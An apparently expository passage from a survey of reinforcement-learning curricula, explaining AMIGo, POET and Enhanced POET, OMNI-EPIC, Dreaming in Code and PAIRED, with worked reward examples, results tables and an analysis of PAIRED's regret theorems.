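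Suppose t* is 5. The teacher gets a reward of −0.3 for choosing a tile that the student reaches in 3 steps, or one in a locked room that the student never enters. It gets 0.7 for a door that the student takes 12 steps to reach and open. After ten successes in a row of more than 5 steps each, t* rises to 6. If the student then reaches and opens the door in 6 steps, the teacher still gets 0.7, but the success doesn't count towards the next rise, which requires more than 6 steps. Once the student needs only 5 steps, the teacher gets −0.3 for the door and has to find a harder goal to get 0.7 again.

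If the student has a probability q of reaching a goal in at least t* steps, the teacher's average reward is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q), or q − 0.3. This is highest at q = 1, so the best goal for the teacher is one that the student always reaches but always needs at least t* steps to reach.

Campero and colleagues compared AMIGo with methods that reward an agent for exploring. RND gives a bonus for unfamiliar states, and RIDE gives one for actions that change the agent's surroundings a lot. The table shows the average reward from the actual task at the end of training, with the standard deviation across five runs. The maximum is just under 1.

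| Method | Key corridor, hard | Key corridor, harder | Obstructed maze, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGo | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.44 ± 0.44 | 0.17 ± 0.34 |
| RND | 0.23 ± 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| RIDE | 0.19 ± 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Two other exploration bonuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice and Bob (reverse game) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No exploration bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the key corridor, the agent has to find the key to a locked room that contains a ball. The hard obstructed maze usually involves opening a door, finding a key of the right colour in a chest and using it to open another door. On three easier tasks, RND and RIDE did about as well as AMIGo. Only AMIGo earned any reward on the two hardest tasks, but it was unreliable. Its standard deviations were large, and it solved the obstructed maze in only one of the five runs.

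AMIGo's success didn't come from the threshold alone. The teacher also received a reward when the student completed the actual task, and a bonus for naming tiles whose contents changed between episodes, which directed it towards things like doors and keys. When Campero and colleagues removed either the reward or the bonus, AMIGo earned nothing on the three hard tasks or on the hardest of the easier ones. They also tried two smoother teacher rewards that peaked at t* instead of jumping there. One failed on the same four tasks and the other on all six.

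Mu and colleagues extended AMIGo to goals stated in words, such as "go to the red door". An agent can't achieve that goal in a grid without a red door, so they added a network that predicts which goals are achievable from the starting state. This network serves a similar purpose to the setter's validity loss.

### Three meanings of "not too hard"

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, groups these methods together as seeking intermediate difficulty. They can disagree sharply about the same goal, as these examples with an AMIGo threshold of 30 show:

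| Goal | Goal GAN | Setter | AMIGo teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reached, in 40 steps | Too easy | Suits a request near f = 1 | +0.7 |
| Reached half the time, in 10 steps | Suitable | Suits a request of f = 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Never reached | Too hard | Suits a request near f = 0 | −0.3 |

Goal GAN uses a few recent attempts to estimate what the solver can nearly do, and this estimate must keep up as the solver changes. AMIGo assumes that longer tasks are harder and that the student will keep managing longer ones. Its rule cannot lower the threshold if the student gets worse. The rule would also count a short task that requires precision, like the block-balancing example in the previous section, as easy however often the student failed at it.

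No experiment has compared all three on the same tasks. Campero and colleagues couldn't run the setter because its code wasn't public, and they left out Goal GAN because it doesn't use the current layout to choose a goal.

Two systems from 2026 keep the success band but return to goals that something has already reached. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trains a second policy, much like Alice, to search grid worlds for states that the solver would find difficult. Another network predicts how often the solver will fail at a goal after several episodes of practice on it, and the solver practises on goals with a predicted failure rate between 0.1 and 0.9. A goal can therefore be suitable even if the solver initially fails at it. Choosing goals from this band helped when the search policy moved at random, but the versions with a trained search policy did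 best. The trained policy added 25 per cent to the number of training steps.

*Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets goals without a trained proposer. It takes random walks from known states, setting new goals outward from the start and new starting points outward from the final goal, and drops those on which the solver's return is too low. With this curriculum, a simulated four-legged robot reached 95 per cent success at climbing a 0.4-metre box in about 65 per cent fewer training rounds than with the next-best curriculum that used no demonstration. It was also the only one of these curricula that taught the robot to climb a 0.7-metre box. But it needs a simulator that can restart from any state and an example of the final goal state, which someone has to supply.

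## How does POET invent obstacle courses and solve them?

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, also sets tasks without a trained proposer. It makes random changes to obstacle courses and keeps the new courses that are neither too hard nor too easy for its current solvers. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) wanted an open-ended process that would keep inventing and solving new problems for as long as it ran. POET therefore has no target task like the flag that Bob eventually had to reach.

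The solvers are simulated two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world. Each must cross a course from left to right, over some mix of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A small neural network reads the walker's joint positions, its speed and ten distance sensors, and drives the motors in its hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. On flat ground, a good walker scores about 350.

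### The loop

POET keeps a list of pairs, each with one course and one agent that trains on it. The list starts with flat ground and an agent with random weights, and can grow to 20 pairs.

To make a new course, POET copies an existing one and changes it slightly. A few numbers describe each course: the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. The change, called a mutation, might add 0.2 to the stump height or 0.4 to the gap width. A random seed then determines the exact size and position of each obstacle.

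To train the agents, POET uses an evolution strategy. For each agent, it makes 512 copies of the weights θ, adds different random noise εᵢ to each copy, and runs them all on the agent's course. It then shifts the weights towards the noise that led to high scores:

θ ← θ + (α/nσ) × Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here E is the score on the course, n is 512, σ sets the size of the noise, and α sets the size of the shift. POET could use any other reinforcement-learning method instead.

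At regular intervals, POET also tests each agent on every other course, both unchanged and after one training step there. If the best candidate for a course outscores the agent already paired with it, POET replaces that agent with a copy of the candidate.

POET's proposer mutates courses at random, so it doesn't learn or receive a reward. Wang and colleagues hand-wrote the rules that determine which courses survive.

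### One mutation, step by step

Suppose a course has stumps up to 0.4 high and its agent scores 215. A course can become a parent once its agent scores at least 200, which usually means the agent can reach the far end. A mutation raises the tallest stumps to 0.6 and adds gaps up to 0.8 wide. POET puts a copy of the parent's agent on the new course, where it scores 120. The new course passes the filter, which requires a score between 50 and 300.

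POET makes 512 such candidates at a time and ranks those that pass by novelty. The novelty of a course is the average distance between its numbers and those of the five most similar courses that POET has admitted so far. (The main text of the paper gives priority to the lowest-scoring candidates instead, but the pseudocode uses novelty.) POET then lets the other agents try the candidate and applies the filter again to the best score:

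| Parent's agent | Best agent after transfer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Not tested | Rejected as too hard |
| 120 | 180 | Eligible for admission |
| 120 | 310 | Rejected as too easy |

If POET admits the course, the best agent starts training on it. Once the agent scores 200, POET can generate new courses from it. The course counts as solved when the agent reaches the end with a score of at least 230, a threshold Wang and colleagues chose to ensure that the walker is reasonably efficient. When the list is full, POET removes the oldest pair.

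POET uses these hand-set numbers on the assumption that an agent scoring 50 on a course can learn it and one scoring 300 has little left to learn. But the filter doesn't guarantee that a course can be solved. Walkers earn points for whatever ground they cover, so a course with an impossibly wide gap halfway along could pass. POET would then train an agent on it in vain until the course became the oldest in the list and was removed. This wastes computation, but random mutation isn't rewarded for producing more courses like it, as a minimax adversary would be.

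### What POET adds to minimal criterion coevolution

The filter comes from research on artificial evolution. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) explains that a minimal criterion is the least an organism must accomplish before it may reproduce. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applied the idea to two populations at once, one of mazes and one of networks that navigate them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Although the method doesn't measure novelty, a single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes.

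Every maze that reproduces this way is solvable, because a network has already solved it. But the method discards any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could have learned to solve it with a little practice. Complexity can therefore increase only by drift. A network also gains nothing by getting better at a maze it has already solved.

POET accepts courses that no agent has solved and trains an agent on each one. This lets difficulty rise faster but loses the guarantee that every course is solvable. POET also adds a preference for novel courses and the transfer of agents between courses, which earlier evolutionary algorithms had used with fixed sets of tasks.

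### Tests against simpler training

To test whether POET was necessary, Wang and colleagues used the same evolution strategy to train new agents directly on courses that POET had solved. They did five runs per course, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps.

| Course | Best score in five direct runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
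| Mixed gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

POET's agents scored above 230 on all five. The directly trained walkers learned to move forward and then stand still in front of a difficult obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. One of them put a foot into a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

In a second comparison, the new agents followed a curriculum that led directly to the target course. It started with flat ground and raised the obstacle settings by a small random step each time the agent scored 200, until they matched the target's. Wang and colleagues graded the targets by how many of three conditions they met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. In the standard difficult version of this walking task, the maximums are 2, 3 and 1. Agents trained with the direct curriculum often solved "challenging" courses, which met one condition, but consistently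 fell short on "very challenging" and "extremely challenging" courses, which met two and three.

The targets came from three runs of POET, each of which took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. In each run, POET tried about 19,000 times to replace an agent with a visitor, and roughly half of the attempts succeeded. Three further runs without transfer solved no extremely challenging courses. This is better evidence that transfer helps than the successful replacements, which don't show it because a visitor can win one comparison by luck.

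Transferring an agent from a harder course back to an easier one can produce improvements that a curriculum that only gets harder would miss. In one example, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward on its knees. At round 400, POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, this upright walker transferred back to the flat course and replaced the kneeling one. After 3,000 rounds, the upright walker scored 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the kneeling agent on flat ground for the same time without transfer, it never stood up and scored 309.

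### Enhanced POET

The original POET compares courses by the few numbers that describe them, so it can't measure the novelty of anything those numbers leave out. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compares courses by how the agents rank on them. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised ranks last on flat ground because it wastes energy, but first on a course with high stumps because it can step over them. This change in ranking shows that stumps pose a new kind of problem.

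To calculate this measure, called PATA-EC, POET runs all its current and past agents on a course. It cuts off very low and very high scores, since these only show that an agent has failed completely or has nothing left to learn. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best. With three agents, the results might be:

| Agent | Flat ground | Slightly rough ground | High stumps |
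|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walker | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cautious walker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker with a raised leg | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their columns. Flat and slightly rough ground are at distance 0, however different they look, while flat ground and high stumps are at distance √2, or about 1.4. On the original courses, PATA-EC produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-made measure did, but needed 82 per cent more computation. Unlike the hand-made measure, it also works for courses that no short list of numbers can describe.

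This allowed Wang and colleagues to use much richer terrain. In Enhanced POET, a small network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. The landscape starts out flat or gently sloping and can become steadily more intricate as mutations add nodes and connections to the network.

They also made transfer stricter. An agent from another course must now beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. The share of successful replacements fell from 50 to 22 per cent, and POET reached the same difficulty with about 80 per cent of the computation it had needed before. Many of the original replacements had probably succeeded by chance.

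An open-ended process has no final score, so progress is hard to measure. Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy for all the agents produced so far in the run, and if POET eventually solves it. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In Enhanced POET it was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's stall to its limited terrain. This is plausible, but Enhanced POET also changed the novelty measure and the transfer rule, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the three changes. A run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 cores, roughly three and a half times the computation of an original run.

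### Three objections

The thresholds look arbitrary. Wang and colleagues justify 200 and 230 by their observations of the walkers, and neither paper tests other values. Enhanced POET removes the hand-made measure of novelty but keeps a hand-set filter for difficulty. Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, reused the threshold of 200 and the 50–300 range, although their walkers could also evolve new leg sizes and had only half as long to finish. POET still worked well enough to produce a wide variety of bodies, so the exact values may not matter much. But this was the same walking task with a similar score, and a task scored on a different scale would need new thresholds.

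POET also produces many specialists instead of one agent that can handle any course. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of an Enhanced POET run on all 80, none could solve most of them. Later agents often failed even on earlier, generally easier courses. Wang and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that POET could train for generality by scoring each agent on several courses together.

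Stensby and colleagues compared POET with a simple curriculum of this kind, which rotated the walkers through five courses and made each obstacle harder as they improved. These walkers did better than POET's on the hardest unseen courses, but worse on POET's own courses and slight variations of them. They also scored lower on flat ground, apparently because they had learned to be careful at the expense of speed. Stensby and colleagues note that their POET runs were too short to reach very difficult courses, so the comparison may understate what POET can do.

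The size of the network may be part of the problem. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, let the agents' networks grow during training. The best version failed on only 10 per cent of the courses that three other versions of the system had produced. This test favours whichever version makes the hardest courses, because no version is tested on its own. The experiment had only two runs per version, because one run could take up to 200,000 processor hours. ACCEL, a later method that also mutates levels, trains a single agent and reaches similar complexity with less computation.

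The third objection is that the comparisons with simpler training used only targets that POET had already solved, so POET could not lose. Wang and colleagues accept that some after-the-fact analysis is unavoidable when an algorithm has no target in advance, and that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular course. For Enhanced POET, they set a rule for choosing targets. From the beginning, middle and end of each of five runs, they took the solved course on which the agent's first score had been lowest. They then tried two training methods on these 15 courses, both directly and with a curriculum that gradually changed flat ground into the target landscape. These methods solved many of the early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the late ones.

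This makes the choice of targets less arbitrary, but the targets are still courses that POET solved. The competing methods also got only as much computation as POET had spent on the target, its line of ancestors and the transfers into them. That budget appears to leave out the training that transferred agents had received on other branches. The experiments therefore show that POET finds courses that are hard to learn by other methods, but not that it would be a good way to learn a course somebody else chose.

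### Worlds written as code

Wang and colleagues expected even Enhanced POET to run out of landscapes that a walker could physically cross. Computer code can describe many more kinds of task, and language models can write it. But with so many possible tasks, choosing by difficulty is no longer enough. A robot could practise kicking a ball into a goal from endless slightly different positions, and it could learn each one but would gain little. *OMNI* (2023) introduced the idea of having a language model judge which tasks are interesting, since it has learned from its training text what people find interesting. Choosing tasks this way worked better than choosing them at random or by the agent's recent progress alone.

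OMNI still chose from a limited range of tasks. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had the language model write the tasks too. The model is given descriptions of similar earlier tasks, including ones that an agent failed to learn, and proposes a new one in words. It then writes a program that builds the world in a physics simulator, calculates the reward and decides when an episode ends. A separate function in the program checks whether the agent has succeeded. If the program doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it. The model also compares the new task with the most similar old ones and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.

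An agent then trains on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier one. If the agent fails, the model can simplify the world or change the reward and let the agent try again. In one run, a small wheeled robot solved 16 tasks and failed 6. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, the model stopped proposing platform tasks that involved pushing objects. After the robot failed on an obstacle course, the model wrote one with fewer obstacles.

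This replaces POET's numerical filter with the language model's judgement of what the agent can learn next. The system also depends on the model to decide whether the agent has succeeded, but its success checks were often wrong, and fifty people agreed with them only 72.7 per cent of the time. When a failed attempt is marked as a success, the unsolved task can enter the archive and become a basis for harder ones.

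Faldor and colleagues measured progress with a version of ANNECS that counts a task only if a language model also judges it interesting. The full system scored significantly higher than versions without the archive or without the request for interesting tasks. The second comparison is partly circular, because the measure counts only interesting tasks and that version doesn't request them. But the full system also scored higher on a separate measure of variety that didn't rely on a model's judgment. Like POET, OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist for each task, and Faldor and colleagues don't test whether these agents can do anything else.

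Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, train one agent to play one difficult game, Craftax. In each episode, the agent explores a new world, gathers materials, makes tools and fights increasingly dangerous creatures. A language model writes easier or altered versions of the game as code. The model might give the agent better equipment at the start, weaken its enemies or place the materials for iron armour nearby. A fifth of the training always takes place in the ordinary game.

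Each new level is a variation on an earlier one. A level can become a parent if the agent succeeds on it at least half the time and on each of its existing offspring less than a quarter of the time. The model therefore works from levels the agent can often solve but whose variations have so far been too hard. Among these, the system favours levels with high learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Before writing the new level, the model receives information on how well the agent does on the parent level and in the real game.

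The agent could ignore the level's goal and collect the game's easy rewards instead. The model then couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one the agent wasn't attempting. Mitsides and colleagues therefore give the agent a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice its latest average return in the real game. They also withhold rewards for achievements that the level provides at the start.

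After two billion steps, the agent's average return in unseen worlds was 48.55. The strongest competitor, with 41.59, was the same kind of agent trained on the ordinary game with no curriculum. Three methods that only selected among random maps did no better. The new agent made iron armour in 47 per cent of episodes, compared with 15 per cent for the best competitor. It also defeated a gnome warrior in 15 per cent, which none of the others managed. To find out what mattered, Mitsides and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time:

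| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Medium-sized language model | 45.88 |
| Small language model | 44.38 |
| Model chooses goals but can't alter the world | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither a parent level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Levels written by a language model without information about the agent were no better than having no curriculum. Choosing parents at random lowered the average only slightly, but success against the gnome warrior fell to 0.6 per cent. The choice of parent seems to matter most for skills that depend on a long chain of earlier ones.

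OMNI-EPIC and Dreaming in Code both keep the language model's weights fixed, so the model adapts only through the information in its prompt. Like POET's mutations, it gets no reward for a good task. Dreaming in Code still relies on hand-set limits for the solve rate and, like Goal GAN, can keep returning to a level whose outcome depends on luck. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring how fast the solve rate is changing, since the solve rate on such a level would stay the same.

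## Why does PAIRED reward its teacher with regret?

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, rewards its teacher for proposing good levels. Unlike POET and Dreaming in Code, it needs no hand-set limits to exclude unsuitable ones. A second solver attempts every level alongside the one in training, and the teacher's reward is regret, the difference between their returns. Both solvers fail an impossible level, so the teacher gets no reward for building one.

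### An environment with blanks to fill in

Dennis and colleagues start from what they call an underspecified environment. It has states, actions, observations and rewards like any other, but the designer leaves some features as free parameters. In the mazes, these are the positions of the start, the goal and the walls. Parameters can also change at every step of an episode, like the forces that twist the hopping robot's joints. A complete setting of the parameters, written θ, gives one level.

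The designer decides only what may vary, and an algorithm has to choose the settings. This is the problem of unsupervised environment design, or UED. Formally, a solution is a function that takes the solver's current policy and gives back a probability distribution over levels. Domain randomisation ignores the policy and gives back the same uniform distribution every time. A minimax adversary aims for the level on which the policy's return is lowest, and PAIRED aims for the level on which its regret is highest:

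regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here U(π, θ) is the average return of policy π on level θ, and π* is the best possible policy for that level. As Samvelyan points out, π* is usually unknown, so exact regret can't be computed. PAIRED uses the second solver in place of π*. *SPADE* (2026), which applies the same idea to language models, uses the solver itself with a hint added to the task.

### Two solvers and a teacher

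PAIRED trains three networks. The protagonist is the solver that the designers want to use afterwards. The antagonist is another solver, on the teacher's side. The teacher builds the levels. (Dennis and colleagues call it the adversary, but it isn't a minimax adversary.)

In each round, the teacher first builds a level. For a maze, it sees the whole grid and a list of random numbers that help it vary its designs. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time. Both solvers then play several episodes on the finished level, and the system estimates the regret as

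regret ≈ antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

The learning rule then adjusts the teacher and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it.

With the maze reward from the first section, 1 − 0.9 × M/250 for arriving on step M, the teacher earns the following (leaving out discounting):

| Level | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Teacher's reward |
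|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but neither solver reaches the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both solvers always reach the goal in 10 steps | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist reaches the goal, in 10 steps | 0.964 | 0 | 0.964 |
| Only the antagonist reaches the goal, in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Only the antagonist reaches the goal, in 200 steps | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

The teacher gets no reward for impossible levels or mastered ones. But it also gets none for a solvable level that is too hard for both solvers, so its reward doesn't distinguish such a level from an impossible one.

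This became a practical problem when Dennis and colleagues tried another way of building mazes. The teacher went through all 169 squares in order and placed the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. Agents trained on these mazes solved routes of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the design that places up to 50 blocks. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained teacher of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes. Both solvers then fail, the regret is zero, and the teacher gets no signal for improving its mazes. So PAIRED needs an untrained teacher that produces solvable levels reasonably often.

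The estimate subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best. Dennis and colleagues found that this made the teacher's reward less noisy. It also means that the teacher can receive a reward when the solvers are equally good. Suppose that success is worth 1 and that each solver makes four attempts, with a 1/2 chance of success on each. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so the estimate averages about 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. The teacher then receives its reward for a level of intermediate difficulty, much like the ones Goal GAN targets, rather than for a real gap between the solvers.

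The two solvers can train on either regret or the environment's own reward, since a solver that raises its return also moves the regret in the right direction. Dennis and colleagues tried both, and solvers trained on the environment's reward learned to solve longer mazes, probably because regret also depends on the other solver's luck, which a solver can neither see nor control. But for the tests on unfamiliar mazes, the best settings had the solvers train on regret.

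### Why easier levels come first

In *PAIRED*, a 2021 post on Google's research blog, Jaques and Dennis explain how regret can produce a curriculum that starts with easy levels. Suppose the antagonist is perfect and the protagonist fails at everything. The teacher's reward then equals the antagonist's return, which is highest where the goal is closest. In the table above, the 10-step maze earns 0.964 and the 200-step maze earns 0.28. The teacher therefore does best by setting the easiest maze the protagonist fails. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the reward for it falls to zero and the teacher has to find a slightly harder one.

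This order depends entirely on a reward for speed. The maze formula includes one, and discounting has the same effect, because it makes a later success worth less. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens without it. They imagine a chain of N states with a reward only at the far end. The chain is always possible to complete, and success is worth 1 however long it takes. The best achievable return is then 1 for every chain, so regret is

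1 − (the solver's chance of reaching the end)

The teacher maximises this reward by making the chain as long as it can, because a beginner's chance of reaching the end by random exploration shrinks exponentially with N. This reward differs from a minimax adversary's only by the constant 1. Gur and colleagues conclude that such a teacher could slow learning even more than random levels would.

Their argument uses true regret, but PAIRED uses an estimate. If a chain is too long for the antagonist, the estimate is zero and the teacher gets no reward, so the antagonist's ability still limits the difficulty. But without a reward for speed, the teacher has no reason to start with the easiest of the levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

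### Choosing without probabilities

Dennis and colleagues also justify regret with an argument from decision theory. Someone deciding under ignorance knows the outcome of each option in each possible state of the world, but not how likely the states are. A designer who doesn't know which levels an agent will meet is in the same position, with policies as the options and levels as the states. Dennis and colleagues take their names for the decision rules from the mathematician John Milnor, who studied such rules axiomatically in *Games Against Nature* (1951).

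| Rule | Usually credited to | Choose the policy with | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | Laplace | the highest average return, treating all levels as equally likely | Domain randomisation |
| Maximin | Wald | the highest return on its worst level | Minimax adversary |
| Minimax regret | Savage | the smallest regret on its worst level | PAIRED |

(Sinn (1980), in *The Principle of Insufficient Reason*, credits minimax regret to Niehans in 1948 as well as to Savage in 1951.)

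Two small examples from the paper show how the rules differ. In both, a return of 75 or more counts as success and a return of 0 or less as failure. In the first example, success is possible on level 1 and impossible on level 2:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | 49.5 | −1 | 1 |

Policy A might be a robot that never moves, and policy B one that tries and wastes a little energy when the task is hopeless. Maximin selects A because A's worst return is 0 and B's is −1. This choice avoids losing 1 point on a level that no policy can solve, but gives up 100 points on a level that B solves. Minimax regret selects B because B never falls more than 1 point short of the best achievable return on either level, while A falls 100 short on level 1.

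The other example is the one from the first section, now with five rivals to the safe policy, each of which scores 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four:

| Policy | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Each of the five rivals | 80 | 0 | 100 |

The best achievable return is 100 on every level, so the safe policy always has a regret of 25. Each rival has a regret of 100 on the level where it fails. Minimax regret and maximin both select the safe policy, but the principle of insufficient reason selects a rival.

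No fixed set of level probabilities makes the safe policy the best choice, because the five rivals' average returns always have a mean of 80, so at least one rival averages 80 or more and beats it. To favour the safe policy, the training distribution has to depend on the policy being trained and give each rival more of the level it fails. This is a good argument for a teacher that reacts to the solver, but not specifically for one that maximises regret, since a minimax adversary reacts too.

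In an appendix, Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that, for deterministic policies in finite environments, any decision rule that meets two conditions amounts to maximising the average return under some teacher that reacts to the policy. The rule must never prefer a totally dominated policy, meaning one whose best return on any level is lower than another policy's worst return on any level. It must also treat policies with the same certain outcome as equal. For minimax regret, the teacher mixes the policy's highest-regret level with a baseline distribution of levels, in proportions that depend on the policy. PAIRED trains its teacher to find high regret without calculating these proportions.

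### When minimising regret guarantees success

The paper's Theorem 1 says when a minimax regret policy is sure to succeed on every level where success is possible. It has three conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is worth more than any failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread of the successes, S_max − S_min, and larger than the spread of the failures, F_max − F_min.
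- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The proof uses the policy from the last condition. This policy succeeds on every solvable level, so its regret there can't exceed the spread of the successes. On an unsolvable level every policy fails, so this policy's regret can't exceed the spread of the failures. Its worst regret is therefore smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has regret there at least as large as the gap, so it can't be the policy with the smallest worst regret.

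Both examples above meet these conditions, with a gap of 75 and spreads of at most 25. The maze reward in Dennis and colleagues' own experiments doesn't. An agent that arrives on the last possible step gets 0.1 and a very fast one gets almost 1, so the successes spread over nearly 0.9 while the gap is only 0.1. Under this reward, an agent that never solves a maze with a 200-step route has a regret of 0.28, while one that takes 200 steps to solve a maze with a 10-step route has a regret of 0.684. An agent minimising its worst regret could therefore give up on long mazes to be quicker in short ones. A smaller bonus for speed would avoid this. With a reward of 1 − 0.4 × M/T, successes would range from 0.6 to 1, which meets the condition and still makes easier mazes worth more to the teacher.

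The theorem also assumes that a policy either succeeds or fails on a level, but a policy that acts at random may succeed in some episodes and fail in others. In the example with the safe policy, an agent that picked one of the five rivals at random at the start of each episode would average 80 on every level. Its worst regret would be 20, lower than the safe policy's 25, yet it would fail in a fifth of its episodes. The assumption matters for PAIRED because its networks choose their actions at random from a learned distribution.

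### When training leads to minimax regret

Theorem 1 is about the minimax regret policy, however it is found. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which PAIRED's protagonist has such a policy. The first is that the protagonist, the antagonist and the teacher are in a Nash equilibrium, so none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. The second is that the teacher and the antagonist jointly give the best response to the protagonist, so they couldn't gain by changing strategy together either.

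With this extra assumption, the teacher and the antagonist count as a single player that can choose any combination of a level and an antagonist policy. This player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games implies that the protagonist's policy keeps the worst regret as small as possible.

A Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the protagonist has low regret in every environment. Suppose that the teacher builds only open rooms and both solvers cross them perfectly, but neither can find its way through a maze. The estimated regret, which is the gap between the two solvers' scores, is zero. If the teacher alone switches to mazes, both solvers fail and the gap is still zero. If the antagonist alone learns to solve mazes, it gains nothing, because the teacher never builds any. The protagonist can't improve on open rooms, so it has no reason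 to change either. All three are in equilibrium, although the protagonist's true regret on mazes is large. To exploit this, the teacher would have to start building mazes and the antagonist would have to learn to solve them.

Dennis and colleagues prove a weaker result for equilibria without this coordination, that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist's policy and bring the regret to zero, so in equilibrium the regret can't be positive. If the antagonist did better on another level, the teacher would switch to it, so there is no such level. How useful this result is depends on the antagonist. If the antagonist is excellent on every level, so is the protagonist, but in the example with open rooms the antagonist gets lost in mazes, so the protagonist may too.

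Together, the two theorems imply that a protagonist in a coordinated equilibrium solves every solvable level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states this guarantee only for environments whose rewards meet the conditions of Theorem 1.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge, and Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium. PAIRED's proofs treat the game as a table of payoffs for a finite set of deterministic policies, but training adjusts the weights of neural networks in small steps, and the minimax theorem doesn't hold for games played with such weights. Monette and colleagues replace the teacher's network with a set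 of adjustable probabilities over a fixed list of levels and add a bonus for spreading the probability across levels. They prove that a version of this method converges, though only to a point where small changes no longer help either side.

### Mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues also trained solvers with PAIRED in the maze experiments from the first section. Their minimax adversary used the same teacher network but no antagonist. PAIRED's teacher began with short routes and few blocks and gradually increased both. Only PAIRED's solvers kept learning longer routes.

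In tests without further training, all the methods did well in nearly empty grids and in grids with 50 scattered blocks, although the minimax-trained agents did significantly worse in the latter. The methods differed more on harder layouts. With PAIRED added, the shares of successful trials in the two difficult mazes from the first section are:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
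| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED also had a large advantage in a grid of sixteen connected rooms. The results suggest that its levels taught something that random blocks don't, since nobody had told the teacher what a maze is. But each percentage comes from only five trained agents, tested ten times each, so one or two unusually good agents could account for much of PAIRED's lead. Even PAIRED's agents failed most of the time, and the method had more settings to tune than the minimax adversary, such as whether the solvers trained on regret.

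A fourth method was meant to represent POET. It kept three minimax adversaries and three solvers, and drew one of each at random for every episode. Its solvers did no better than those trained on random levels, which Dennis and colleagues treat as evidence that a population doesn't fix the problems of minimax training. That seems right, but the result is weak evidence about POET, which has no minimax adversaries. The method also lacked POET's difficulty filter, so nothing excluded impossible mazes.

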